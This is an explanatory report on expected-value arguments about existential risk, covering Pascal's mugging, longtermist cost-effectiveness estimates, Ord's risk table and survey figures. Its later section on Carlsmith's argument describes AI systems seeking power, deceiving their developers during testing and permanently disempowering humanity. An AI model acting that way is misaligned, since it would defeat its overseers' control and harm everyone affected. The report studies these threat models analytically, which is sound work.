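# Arguments from small probabilities of existential catastrophe, and why sceptics reject them

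## The argument in outline and the ideas it rests on

Some philosophers, scientists and campaigners argue that humanity should put great effort into preventing its own extinction even if extinction is unlikely. In its simplest form, their argument is that a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss gives a large expected loss, and that effort should go where it reduces expected loss the most. For example, if a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, a programme that lowers its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, without counting the people who would have been born later.

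People have made this argument about asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, and in recent years most often about artificial intelligence. Critics reject it for largely unrelated reasons, and the two sides often misunderstand each other because they use the same words to mean different things.

### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The definition includes loss of potential because some futures without extinction look about as bad. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives examples: a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, an oppressive world regime that technology makes permanent, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

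The extinction at issue is premature extinction, since humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe. The slow evolution of *Homo sapiens* into another species that could think and feel as well as humans do would not in itself be a catastrophe.

Permanence is hard to establish. Greaves points out that someone who lived through a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain, shortly afterwards, whether it would last. Philosophers also dispute how bad early extinction would be. On the view that the world's goodness is the sum of all the welfare it ever contains, the loss is enormous. The implications are less clear on the view that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people.

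### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* illustrates this with a coin toss. A player pays $1 to enter and receives $3 if the coin lands heads, which leaves the player $2 up or $1 down. The expected value is (2 × ½) + (−1 × ½), or 50 cents, so the game is worth playing. Under standard decision theory, one should choose the action with the highest expected value. When the values measure how much outcomes matter to someone, rather than dollars, philosophers call the sum expected utility.

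Most people act on something close to this rule whenever they get into a car. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), estimates in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* that American roads saw 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, or about one for every nine million ten-mile drives. By NHTSA's figures, a seat belt cuts the risk of fatal injury by 45 per cent for someone in the front seat of a car, so wearing one for a ten-mile drive saves the wearer's life with a probability of roughly one in 20 million. (This is a rough figure because the death rate includes pedestrians and motorcyclists, and most of the drivers it covers already wore belts.) Yet 91.3 per cent of Americans wore a belt in 2025, and it was reasonable to do so. If a driver values staying alive at, say, $10 million, a one-in-20-million chance of saving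 their life is worth 50 cents, which is enough to justify the two seconds it takes to buckle up. Over 50 years of two such trips a day, the chance that the belt saves the driver's life rises to about one in 550.

Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a one in 3,000 chance of burning down in a given year. The expected loss is $100, but an insurer has costs to cover and charges $150 for fire insurance. The owner who buys it loses $50 a year on average. Buying it still makes sense if losing the house would be more than 3,000 times as bad for the owner as losing $150. The result of an expected-value calculation therefore depends on how bad the worst outcome would be, and the market price of what is lost may be a poor guide to that. A calculation about extinction also depends on how bad extinction would be, and extinction has no market price.

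Professionals routinely guard against unlikely dangers. Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, notes that a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, but pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Lewis concludes that a risk of one in a million is well within the range that sensible people try to reduce. Other things equal, working on a risk ten times smaller is worth a tenth as much, which is still far from worthless.

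### Three probabilities that the debate runs together

"The probability is small" can mean at least three things here:

- the chance that the catastrophe happens, if nobody does anything more about it;
- the chance that a given action (a donation, a career, a law) prevents it;
- the chance that the future lost would have been vast, with far more people in it than are alive today.

Suppose that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century, and that one researcher's career would lower that chance by one in a million, from 10 per cent to 9.9999 per cent. A 10 per cent risk is not small, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how likely the career is to prevent extinction. We know only that this likelihood can't exceed 10 per cent, since no action can prevent a disaster that was not going to happen. The one in a million must also be a net figure. Research meant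 to help can backfire, so the chance that it causes the disaster must be subtracted from the chance that it prevents it.

The expected number of lives saved is larger if future people are counted too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a surviving humanity has a one in 100 chance of going on to produce ten trillion more people. The career then has a one in 100 million chance of saving that future, which comes to 100,000 lives in expectation, compared with 8,000 from the present population. The larger figure depends on a smaller probability, and a person could accept the argument for the sake of those now alive without extending it to future people.

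The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, uses a story to distinguish the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that an action will prevent it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.) God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the toss in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but that is no reason to hand over the wallet, because the chance that the stranger can affect the coin is tiny. Thornley thinks work on AI safety is different, because a person who wants to influence AI is only a few acquaintances away from the heads of governments and laboratories. That person's chance of making a difference, in Thornley's view, is small but not absurdly small.

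How small the probability looks depends on who is acting. In the discussion under Thornley's post, one reader pointed out that the argument is usually about what society or the US government should do, and that a government can affect a large risk even if one person's contribution is tiny. Thornley agreed. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* gives what it describes as a conservative estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly cut the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000. If the effect is proportional to the money, a one-in-a-million reduction, as in the example above, would cost $100 million. Nobody has measured any of this, and the estimate could be far too high or far too low.

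Each of the three probabilities has its own doubters. Some doubt the chance of catastrophe because they think that AI takeover is science fiction or that the published percentages are guesswork. Others accept the danger but doubt that anyone knows what would reduce it. A third group accepts both figures but thinks that humanity's future will probably be short or modest anyway, so that there is less to lose than the argument supposes. This is a difficulty for defenders because the higher the risk in every century, the less likely humanity is to last long enough to have a vast future. Finally, some critics accept all three probabilities but object to multiplying them.

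### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The seat-belt figure and the 10 per cent for AI are both called probabilities, but people arrive at them in different ways. Statisticians work out the death rate on the roads by taking a large set of past cases, called the reference class, and counting how often a death occurred. No such set exists for the extinction of a technological civilisation, so a figure for that is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone whose credence in a catastrophe is 10 per cent thinks it is as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

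Both uses are legitimate. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) puts a guess about a football match at the clearly subjective end of the range and the decay of a radioactive atom at the objective end. The statistician David Spiegelhalter (2024), in *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, shows how easily one turns into the other. He asks people for the chance that a coin he is about to toss will land heads, and they say one half. He then tosses it, peeks, covers it up and asks again. Most people repeat "one half", more reluctantly, although the outcome is now settled and the number describes only their ignorance of it. Sometimes he uses a two-headed coin, in which case even the first answer relied on the mistaken assumption that the coin was fair.

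Spiegelhalter goes further, arguing that every probability involves judgement outside the quantum world and a few well-behaved cases such as dice, gas molecules and genetic inheritance. The road figure does too, since applying it to tonight's drive assumes that the driver and the road are close to average. If that is right, a critic cannot dismiss a figure for extinction merely because it is subjective. A better objection is that it cannot be checked. Anyone can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rained on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. A forecast of human extinction cannot be tested this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would survive to record it.

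Existential risks differ in this respect. For asteroids there is a record of past impacts, and Lewis puts the rate of "planet killer" collisions at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. One reader of that essay suggested taking such a number at face value, however small, because it rests on well-understood models, whereas a number that someone has more or less made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis partly agreed, but preferred to reduce the less reliable number, perhaps by a lot, and then treat the result like any other probability. Much of the later argument about evidence concerns whether anyone can make that reduction in a principled way.

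### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Sceptics often compare the case for reducing existential risk to a famous argument for believing in God. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, and argued that a person should bet on it all the same. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, a believer receives an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has some finite value. Let *p* be the probability that God exists and *f* the value of a believer's life if there is no God. The expected value of belief is then

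(∞ × *p*) + *f* × (1 − *p*) = ∞

for any *p* above zero, while the expected value of unbelief is finite. The size of *p* drops out, so the advice is the same at one in two and at one in a trillion. Critics have replied that infinite value may make no sense, and that the bet works equally well for rival gods who reward different beliefs, or for one who admits only atheists to heaven.

Pascal's mugging uses a huge finite stake instead of an infinite one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named it in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are mathematical shorthand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many layers. The mugger's number, with four arrows, is far larger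 still.

Standard formal versions of Occam's razor make a hypothesis less probable the more information it takes to describe, and 3^^^^3 takes very little. The threatened harm can therefore grow much faster than its probability shrinks, so multiplying the two gives an enormous expected loss. Yudkowsky did not conclude that anyone should pay. He would sooner have doubted his own understanding of rationality, but he worried that an AI built to calculate this way would hand over the money. He offered no solution and asked philosophers for one.

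Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with more manageable numbers. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The wallet holds ten livres, worth one happy day to Pascal, who puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected profit of nearly 100 happy days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. Dylan Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, brought the story closer to the subject of this report by replacing the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act affects it.

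To a sceptic, an appeal for money to protect trillions of future people sounds much like the mugger's. Defenders most often reply that the chance of catastrophe is far higher than one in 10 quadrillion. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an article in the newsletter Thing of Things, puts the risk of extinction from AI at perhaps 1 per cent and notes that people reason about 1 per cent chances all the time. This answers the objection that the danger is fanciful, but not the objection, raised by a reader in the comments, that a typical person's influence on the danger may still be vanishingly small.

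### The positions

Defenders disagree about whether the argument needs small probabilities. Some multiply a small probability by the very large value at stake, and hold that even a tiny cut in the risk outweighs most other good works because so much of what matters lies in the future. Others reject that reasoning. They put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent or more, and say that ordinary prudence and a normal concern for people now alive are enough to justify reducing it.

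Some sceptics say that the probabilities have no evidence behind them, and others that the stakes are inflated. Still others would give up the rule of maximising expected value rather than let a minuscule chance dictate what they do. Decision theorists also question the rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it. Engineers who work on reactors and aircraft have their own methods for estimating the risk of disasters too rare to measure from past records, and physicists have debated how far to trust a calculation that a particle collider will not destroy the Earth. People disagree about whether such methods apply to AI. They also disagree about the argument's place in politics, since a person can find it good enough for a private donation and still deny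 that a government may tax or regulate because of it.

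## The case for acting on a small chance of an enormous loss

To use the expected-value argument to advise on spending, its defenders must estimate how much a catastrophe would destroy and how much a given sum would lower its probability. They must then compare the result with the good the same money could do elsewhere.

### What extinction would destroy

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite. The majority view is right if only deaths are counted, since in a world of eight billion people the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential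 Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes Parfit's reason: the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction would cut off nearly all of human history.

Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors rebuild. If they never did, the war that left 80 million people alive would itself be an existential catastrophe, and most of the difference he saw between that war and extinction would disappear.

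Counting unborn people as part of the loss is a moral choice, and Bostrom makes it openly. He assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life has the same value whenever it takes place and whether or not the person already exists. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, defend the assumption about timing with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two in a hundred years. It seems clear that one should save the two. The example is a good reason not to discount suffering by its date, but it doesn't help decide whether someone who never comes into existence has lost anything. Greaves and colleagues grant that extinction looks much less bad on a "person-affecting" view, according to which making people's lives good has value but adding more people does not.

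Anyone who counts future people needs a rough estimate of how many there will be. Greaves and colleagues suppose that humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, and that ten billion people live in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so 10¹⁷ people would live in that time, and a 0.1 per cent chance of this gives an expected 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, people. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have ever lived.

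### Bostrom's astronomical numbers

Bostrom had reached much larger figures before his 2013 paper, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He imagined humanity settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, with ten billion people around each of its roughly 10¹³ stars. That makes 10²³ people at a time, so every second of delay in getting there means that more than ten trillion potential lives are never lived.

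Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than about developing technology quickly, even though this argument seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

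He reached a more modest conclusion for people who hold a person-affecting view. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he put on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". He added that some people now alive might live to enjoy the settled universe if medicine learned to halt ageing in time. They would have a reason to want settlement to happen soon as well as safely, and would have to trade speed against safety.

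The 2013 paper contains the figure that people quote most often, 10⁵² future lives. It assumes that minds can run on computers, and that future people build such computers around the stars within reach. The steps are these:

- Computers powered by one star could carry out 10⁴² operations per second, according to the futurist Robert Bradbury.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so one star could support 10²⁵ minds at once.
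- Stars last five billion years on average, which gives 5 × 10³⁴ years of life per star.
- Bostrom's figures for the size and density of the reachable universe imply about 3 × 10¹⁹ stars, and so roughly 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each.

Nobody has built such a computer or run a human mind on one, and Bostrom assumed only a 1 per cent chance that the figure was correct. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. The numbers he gives actually multiply to 10³⁰, but the error does not change the conclusion, because either product is far larger than the good anyone could do by spending the money another way. When the stakes are this high, the size of the probability hardly affects the conclusion, much as in Pascal's wager.

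Bostrom also ran the calculation without space travel or digital minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. From this he derived "maxipok", a rule of thumb rather than an absolute principle, which tells people acting for the good of humanity as a whole to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. In a note, he acknowledged unresolved problems with extremely small chances, which he had also explored in his dialogue where Pascal hands over his wallet.

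### What a billion dollars might buy

Bostrom's calculations estimate the value of reducing risk but not the cost. Greaves and MacAskill estimate the cost in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They define strong longtermism as the view that, in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that are best for the far future, meaning roughly everything more than a century away. They estimate that the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, but they also test the argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure excludes space settlement and digital minds. It corresponds to ten billion people per century for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species survives.

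Their main example is AI. They report that expert judgement tends to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at between 1 and 10 per cent, but they use 0.1 per cent for the coming century as a highly conservative figure. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on safety research and policy would avert at least 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. One per cent of 0.1 per cent is one in 100,000, so the money has at least that chance of preventing a catastrophe.

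Suppose first that only the eight billion people now alive count. A one in 100,000 chance of saving all of them is worth 80,000 lives, at $12,500 each. Greaves and MacAskill compare their options with insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria and, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2020, save a life for about $4,000. On these numbers a donor who cares only about living people should buy bednets. (A government might still find $12,500 a bargain, since it would ordinarily pay far more to save one of its citizens, but that belongs to the question of public policy.)

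If 10¹⁴ future lives count, a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe is worth a billion lives in expectation. If AI safety work can buy that chance for $1 billion, the expected cost is $1 per life. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so AI safety would be 4,000 times as cost-effective.

Both calculations use the same probability and price. The $12,500 figure does not depend on how long humanity will last, so even someone who expects extinction in a few centuries whatever happens can accept it. But the figure changes with the assumed probabilities. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent and the money still averts one catastrophe in a hundred, the cost falls to $1,250, and AI safety becomes more cost-effective than bednets even if only living people count. The two are equally cost-effective at a catastrophe risk of about 0.3 per cent.

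The $1 figure depends on the same probabilities and on the size of the future. If the future held a thousandth as many people, saving a life would cost $1,000. But at Greaves and MacAskill's odds, AI safety matches bednets with only 25 billion lives at stake, which is the present population plus less than two centuries of births at ten billion a century. A person can therefore favour AI safety over bednets by counting only the next few generations. The stronger claim that AI safety is thousands of times better does depend on a long future.

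The cost of each expected life saved is quite different for asteroids and pandemics. The table shows these costs, calculated from the risks and budgets that Greaves and MacAskill use.

| Use of the money | Only the 8 billion now alive | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | $12,500 | $1 | $0.0001 |
| Pandemic preparedness | $69 million | $5,500 | $0.55 |
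| Finding the remaining large asteroids | $45 billion | $3.6 million | $360 |
| Bednets | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The column for living people understates the benefits of pandemic preparedness because it counts only deaths in an outbreak that kills everyone, and stronger health systems would also save many people in smaller outbreaks. Even so, on the most cautious estimate of the future, AI is the only one of the three causes that beats bednets, and its figures have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

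Cost estimates can be unstable even when the risks have been measured. Greaves and MacAskill's chapter with Thornley uses an older estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction by asteroid this century. With 10¹⁴ future lives, that saves 50 million lives at $400 each, about 9,000 times less than the asteroid figure in the table. Most of the gap arises because the table assumes a much lower initial risk, about one in 15 billion. That risk is lower partly because of progress in finding asteroids, as it covers only very large ones that astronomers had not yet found. It also depends on a guess that even an asteroid more than ten kilometres across would have only a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity.

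Greaves and MacAskill give an example of AI figures that would make the argument fail. If the expected future is 10¹⁴ lives, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent and $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of that risk, each life saved costs $100,000, and bednets save lives for far less. They consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable, but acknowledge that this is contentious. Their estimate of what the money can achieve also assumes that few people are working on the problem. When they wrote, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

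AI also helps their argument for a reason other than cost. Extinction matters much less on a person-affecting view, but an AI catastrophe might leave a vast population under the indefinite rule of a superintelligent system, or of a dictator who controlled one. Preventing that would improve lives that somebody will live in any case, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that most plausible views about future people, including most person-affecting ones, give weight to this. The $12,500 calculation assumes that every AI catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, so it does not describe these cases well.

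### Small probabilities in ordinary life

A one in 100,000 chance of success means a 99.999 per cent chance that the billion dollars prevents no catastrophe. Critics compare this to Pascal's mugging, and defenders answer that people often act on smaller chances without being thought gullible. Greaves and MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that wearing a helmet or a seat belt is hardly fanatical. Those precautions remove only part of the risk, so the chance that they save a life on such a journey is below one in a million. The chance that the billion dollars prevents a catastrophe is at least ten times higher. People also pay engineers to inspect bridges that will almost certainly stay up.

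Small risks add up over a cyclist's thousands of journeys, whereas humanity will face the arrival of superintelligent AI only once, but even a person who planned to cycle just once in their life would have good reason to wear a helmet. The more troubling difference is that cyclists' deaths appear in official statistics, while the one in 100,000 is the product of two judgements. The comparison shows that a probability of this size can justify action, but not whether this estimate is right.

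Only a society or a very rich donor could spend $1 billion for a one in 100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe. If the effect is proportional, a person who gives $10,000 towards that sum contributes a one in ten billion chance. Greaves and MacAskill concede that few everyday decisions involve odds that small. They suspect that our intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable, and would sooner trust our judgement about what society should do. This has some force, because 100,000 people giving $10,000 each would raise the whole billion. If each of them refused on the ground that one in ten billion is negligible, they would together turn down a one in 100,000 chance that most of them might think worth taking.

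People who vote for the sake of others are acting on a small chance of a large public benefit. In an election with ten million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is between one in a million and one in ten million. That chance shrinks as the electorate grows, but the result also affects more people, so a vote in a large country can be worth about as much as a vote in a small one. Anyone who thinks voting worthwhile for this reason already accepts that a small chance of a large benefit can be a good reason to act.

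The probabilities in these examples are all far higher than Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. Greaves and MacAskill regard the worry about tiny probabilities as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail, and some philosophers would treat chances below a certain threshold as zero.

### A 1 per cent chance of high stakes

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that a good argument that humanity's future will be short does not show that the stakes are low. His principle is that a 1 per cent credence in a model with extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, wherever the other 99 per cent of one's credence goes. He was responding to *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in which several contributors doubt that efforts to improve the far future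 are worth as much as longtermists believe.

The arithmetic is simple. Take a pessimistic model on which humanity dies out after another 100 billion lives, and an optimistic one on which it goes on to 10¹⁶. A person who is 99 per cent sure of the pessimistic model should expect

(0.99 × 10¹¹) + (0.01 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 10¹⁴

future lives. Being almost certain of the pessimistic model lowers the expected future to a hundredth of the optimistic figure, and leaves it about a thousand times larger than the pessimistic one. To make the stakes low, a critic would have to show that the optimistic model is vanishingly unlikely. Showing that it is probably false is not enough.

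Chappell adds that the calculation fails if another possibility has equally high stakes on the opposite side and cancels the first one out. Suppose a person gives 1 per cent credence to a model on which an AI safety programme saves 10¹⁶ lives, and another 1 per cent to a model on which the same programme leads to the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, perhaps by making dangerous systems easier to build. The two offset each other, so the decision depends on the person's other beliefs. Chappell thinks many projects avoid this problem, because it would be surprising if a global nuclear war turned out to be good for the long-run future, or if better education and honest government turned out to be bad for it. That is plausible for wars and schools, but less obvious for research on a technology whose effects even specialists struggle to predict.

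A reader raised a different difficulty in the comments. Anyone who takes a vast future seriously must think humanity has a fair chance of surviving thousands of centuries in a row, which seems to require near-certainty of survival in each. If the risk of extinction is one in 1,000 in the 50th century and halves every century after that, it falls to about one in 10¹⁸ by the 100th, and being that confident of survival seems as rash as the pessimist's confidence.

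The same reader later withdrew the objection after realising that the risk can fall much more slowly. It could be one in two in the second century, one in three in the third, and one in 100 in the 100th. None of these figures is overconfident, yet the chance of surviving *N* centuries is then 1/*N*, and the expected length of the future, which is the sum of those chances, has no upper limit. But the sum grows so slowly that it reaches only about 17 centuries over the billion years that the Earth should remain habitable. This pattern would produce an enormous future only if the early risk were much lower or the population kept growing, so the reader may have withdrawn the objection too soon.

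Chappell dismisses Pascal's mugger by giving the mugger's claims a vanishingly low credence, and does not claim that every imaginable high-stakes story deserves a credence of 1 per cent. He accepts that other people may give a long and prosperous future a similarly low credence if they sincerely think the evidence warrants it. David Thorstad, whose work Chappell was criticising, does so. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) replies that detailed claims about the far future start out with very low probabilities and need substantial argument to reach even 1 per cent.

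## The view that the chance of catastrophe is not small

Many people who work on existential risk deny that they are arguing from a small probability. They put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent or much more, and at those odds the danger deserves attention even if we don't count trillions of future people.

Yudkowsky has written that he regrets inventing the phrase "Pascal's mugging", because people now use it for any appeal with high stakes, whatever its probability. The puzzle he named arises only with numbers like the mugger's 3^^^^3. The universe within range of our telescopes has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and Yudkowsky thinks nothing on that scale should cause the problem, so even Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives would not. He thinks Pascal's wager is a bad argument because the probability is low, and that high stakes are no evidence of a low probability.

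Yudkowsky also rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by huge payoffs to decide what to do about existential risk. He argues that humanity faces several serious dangers at once, so someone who has found only a tiny chance of affecting the world's fate should be able to find a better one. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 95 per cent. To answer him, a critic therefore has to dispute that estimate, not just show that Bostrom's multiplication is unsound.

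### Ord's table

The best-known set of estimates is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. He gave these chances of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
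| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| All sources, including some smaller ones | 1 in 6 |

Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The estimates also allow for the precautions he expected people to take, so he thought the risk would be higher if people carried on as usual.

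The figures for natural hazards have the most evidence behind them. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 500 million, so the true risk is almost certainly far lower. There is no such record for AI. Ord has explained his 1 in 10 estimate as the product of two judgements: a roughly even chance that people build something more intelligent than themselves this century, and a one in five chance that humanity does not come through the transition.

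Rejecting the AI figure altogether still leaves a total of about 9 per cent, nearly all of it from engineered pandemics and the two rows for unforeseen and other dangers. Those two rows are at least as speculative as the one for AI.

In October 2023 Ord still put the risk from AI at 10 per cent. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book, because the highest-emission scenarios had become less likely. He also judged that the risk from nuclear war had risen with the war in Ukraine.

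### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then working on existential risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the danger from AI into smaller steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He wanted to estimate the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070 without anyone intending it. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. These systems would also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

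He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, much as engineers do with event trees:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
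4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
5. They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, permanently (40 per cent).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent.

The third and fifth premises lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to make a system that would never seek power in any circumstances, but perhaps not so hard to make one that behaved well in the circumstances it would actually meet. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many faults, unless a system was actively deceiving its developers. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humanity permanently losing control, and that a disaster of that size might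 lead governments to act. He was more pessimistic about the fourth because he expected less careful developers to deploy risky systems and others to feel pressure to keep up.

Carlsmith released these numbers in April 2021. By May 2022 his overall estimate was above 10 per cent. Fairly modest changes to the premises' probabilities are enough to produce such an estimate. Raising the third and fifth from 40 to 60 per cent brings the product to nearly 12 per cent. A reader in late 2026 who regards the first two premises as settled, now that companies compete to build ever more capable AI agents, would get 10 per cent without changing the other four. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the results ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood.

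### Whether many stages make the answer too low

Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in calculations of this kind the "multiple-stage fallacy". In a well-known example from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent overall. Trump won the nomination. One surprise does not prove that the estimate was wrong, but the method had a weakness. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fourth should be well above 50 per cent. When people estimate the later stages, they find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier ones have already happened.

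People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80 per cent can give the same argument a probability of at most 51 per cent when it is split into three premises, 26 per cent with six and 11 per cent with ten. Besides, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For instance, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that Carlsmith's second premise requires.

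Carlsmith discussed all three problems himself. He treated the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two for other routes to the same disaster. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The agreement is weak reassurance, because he had deliberately kept the numbers consistent and, as he said, was already used to thinking in six steps.

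A reader of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5 per cent risk means 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". In the discussion of the draft, Carlsmith conceded that splitting a claim into stages may bias the answer, but pointed out that refusing to split it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. Both are right about the direction of the error they describe, but neither can say how large it is. Carlsmith also thought his estimate might be too high, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

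### What AI researchers expect

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues, of the research group AI Impacts, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15 per cent, responded. Some were asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 14.4 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

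The answers varied with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked a different group how likely the same outcome was to result from humans being unable to control advanced AI, with no time limit, and the median answer was 10 per cent. They asked another group about the outcome without specifying a time limit or a cause, and the median was 5 per cent. The outcome cannot be more likely to result from one cause than to happen at all, so many respondents were evidently not reporting firm, worked-out probabilities. The low response rate is another reason for care, since people who worry about AI may have been more or less willing than others to take part.

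The survey is still good evidence that concern extends well beyond a few campaigners, and the median researcher's 5 per cent matches Carlsmith's original figure. It doesn't show that the concern is well founded, and forecasters with strong track records gave much lower figures in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The survey is also three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

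### The warnings of 2026

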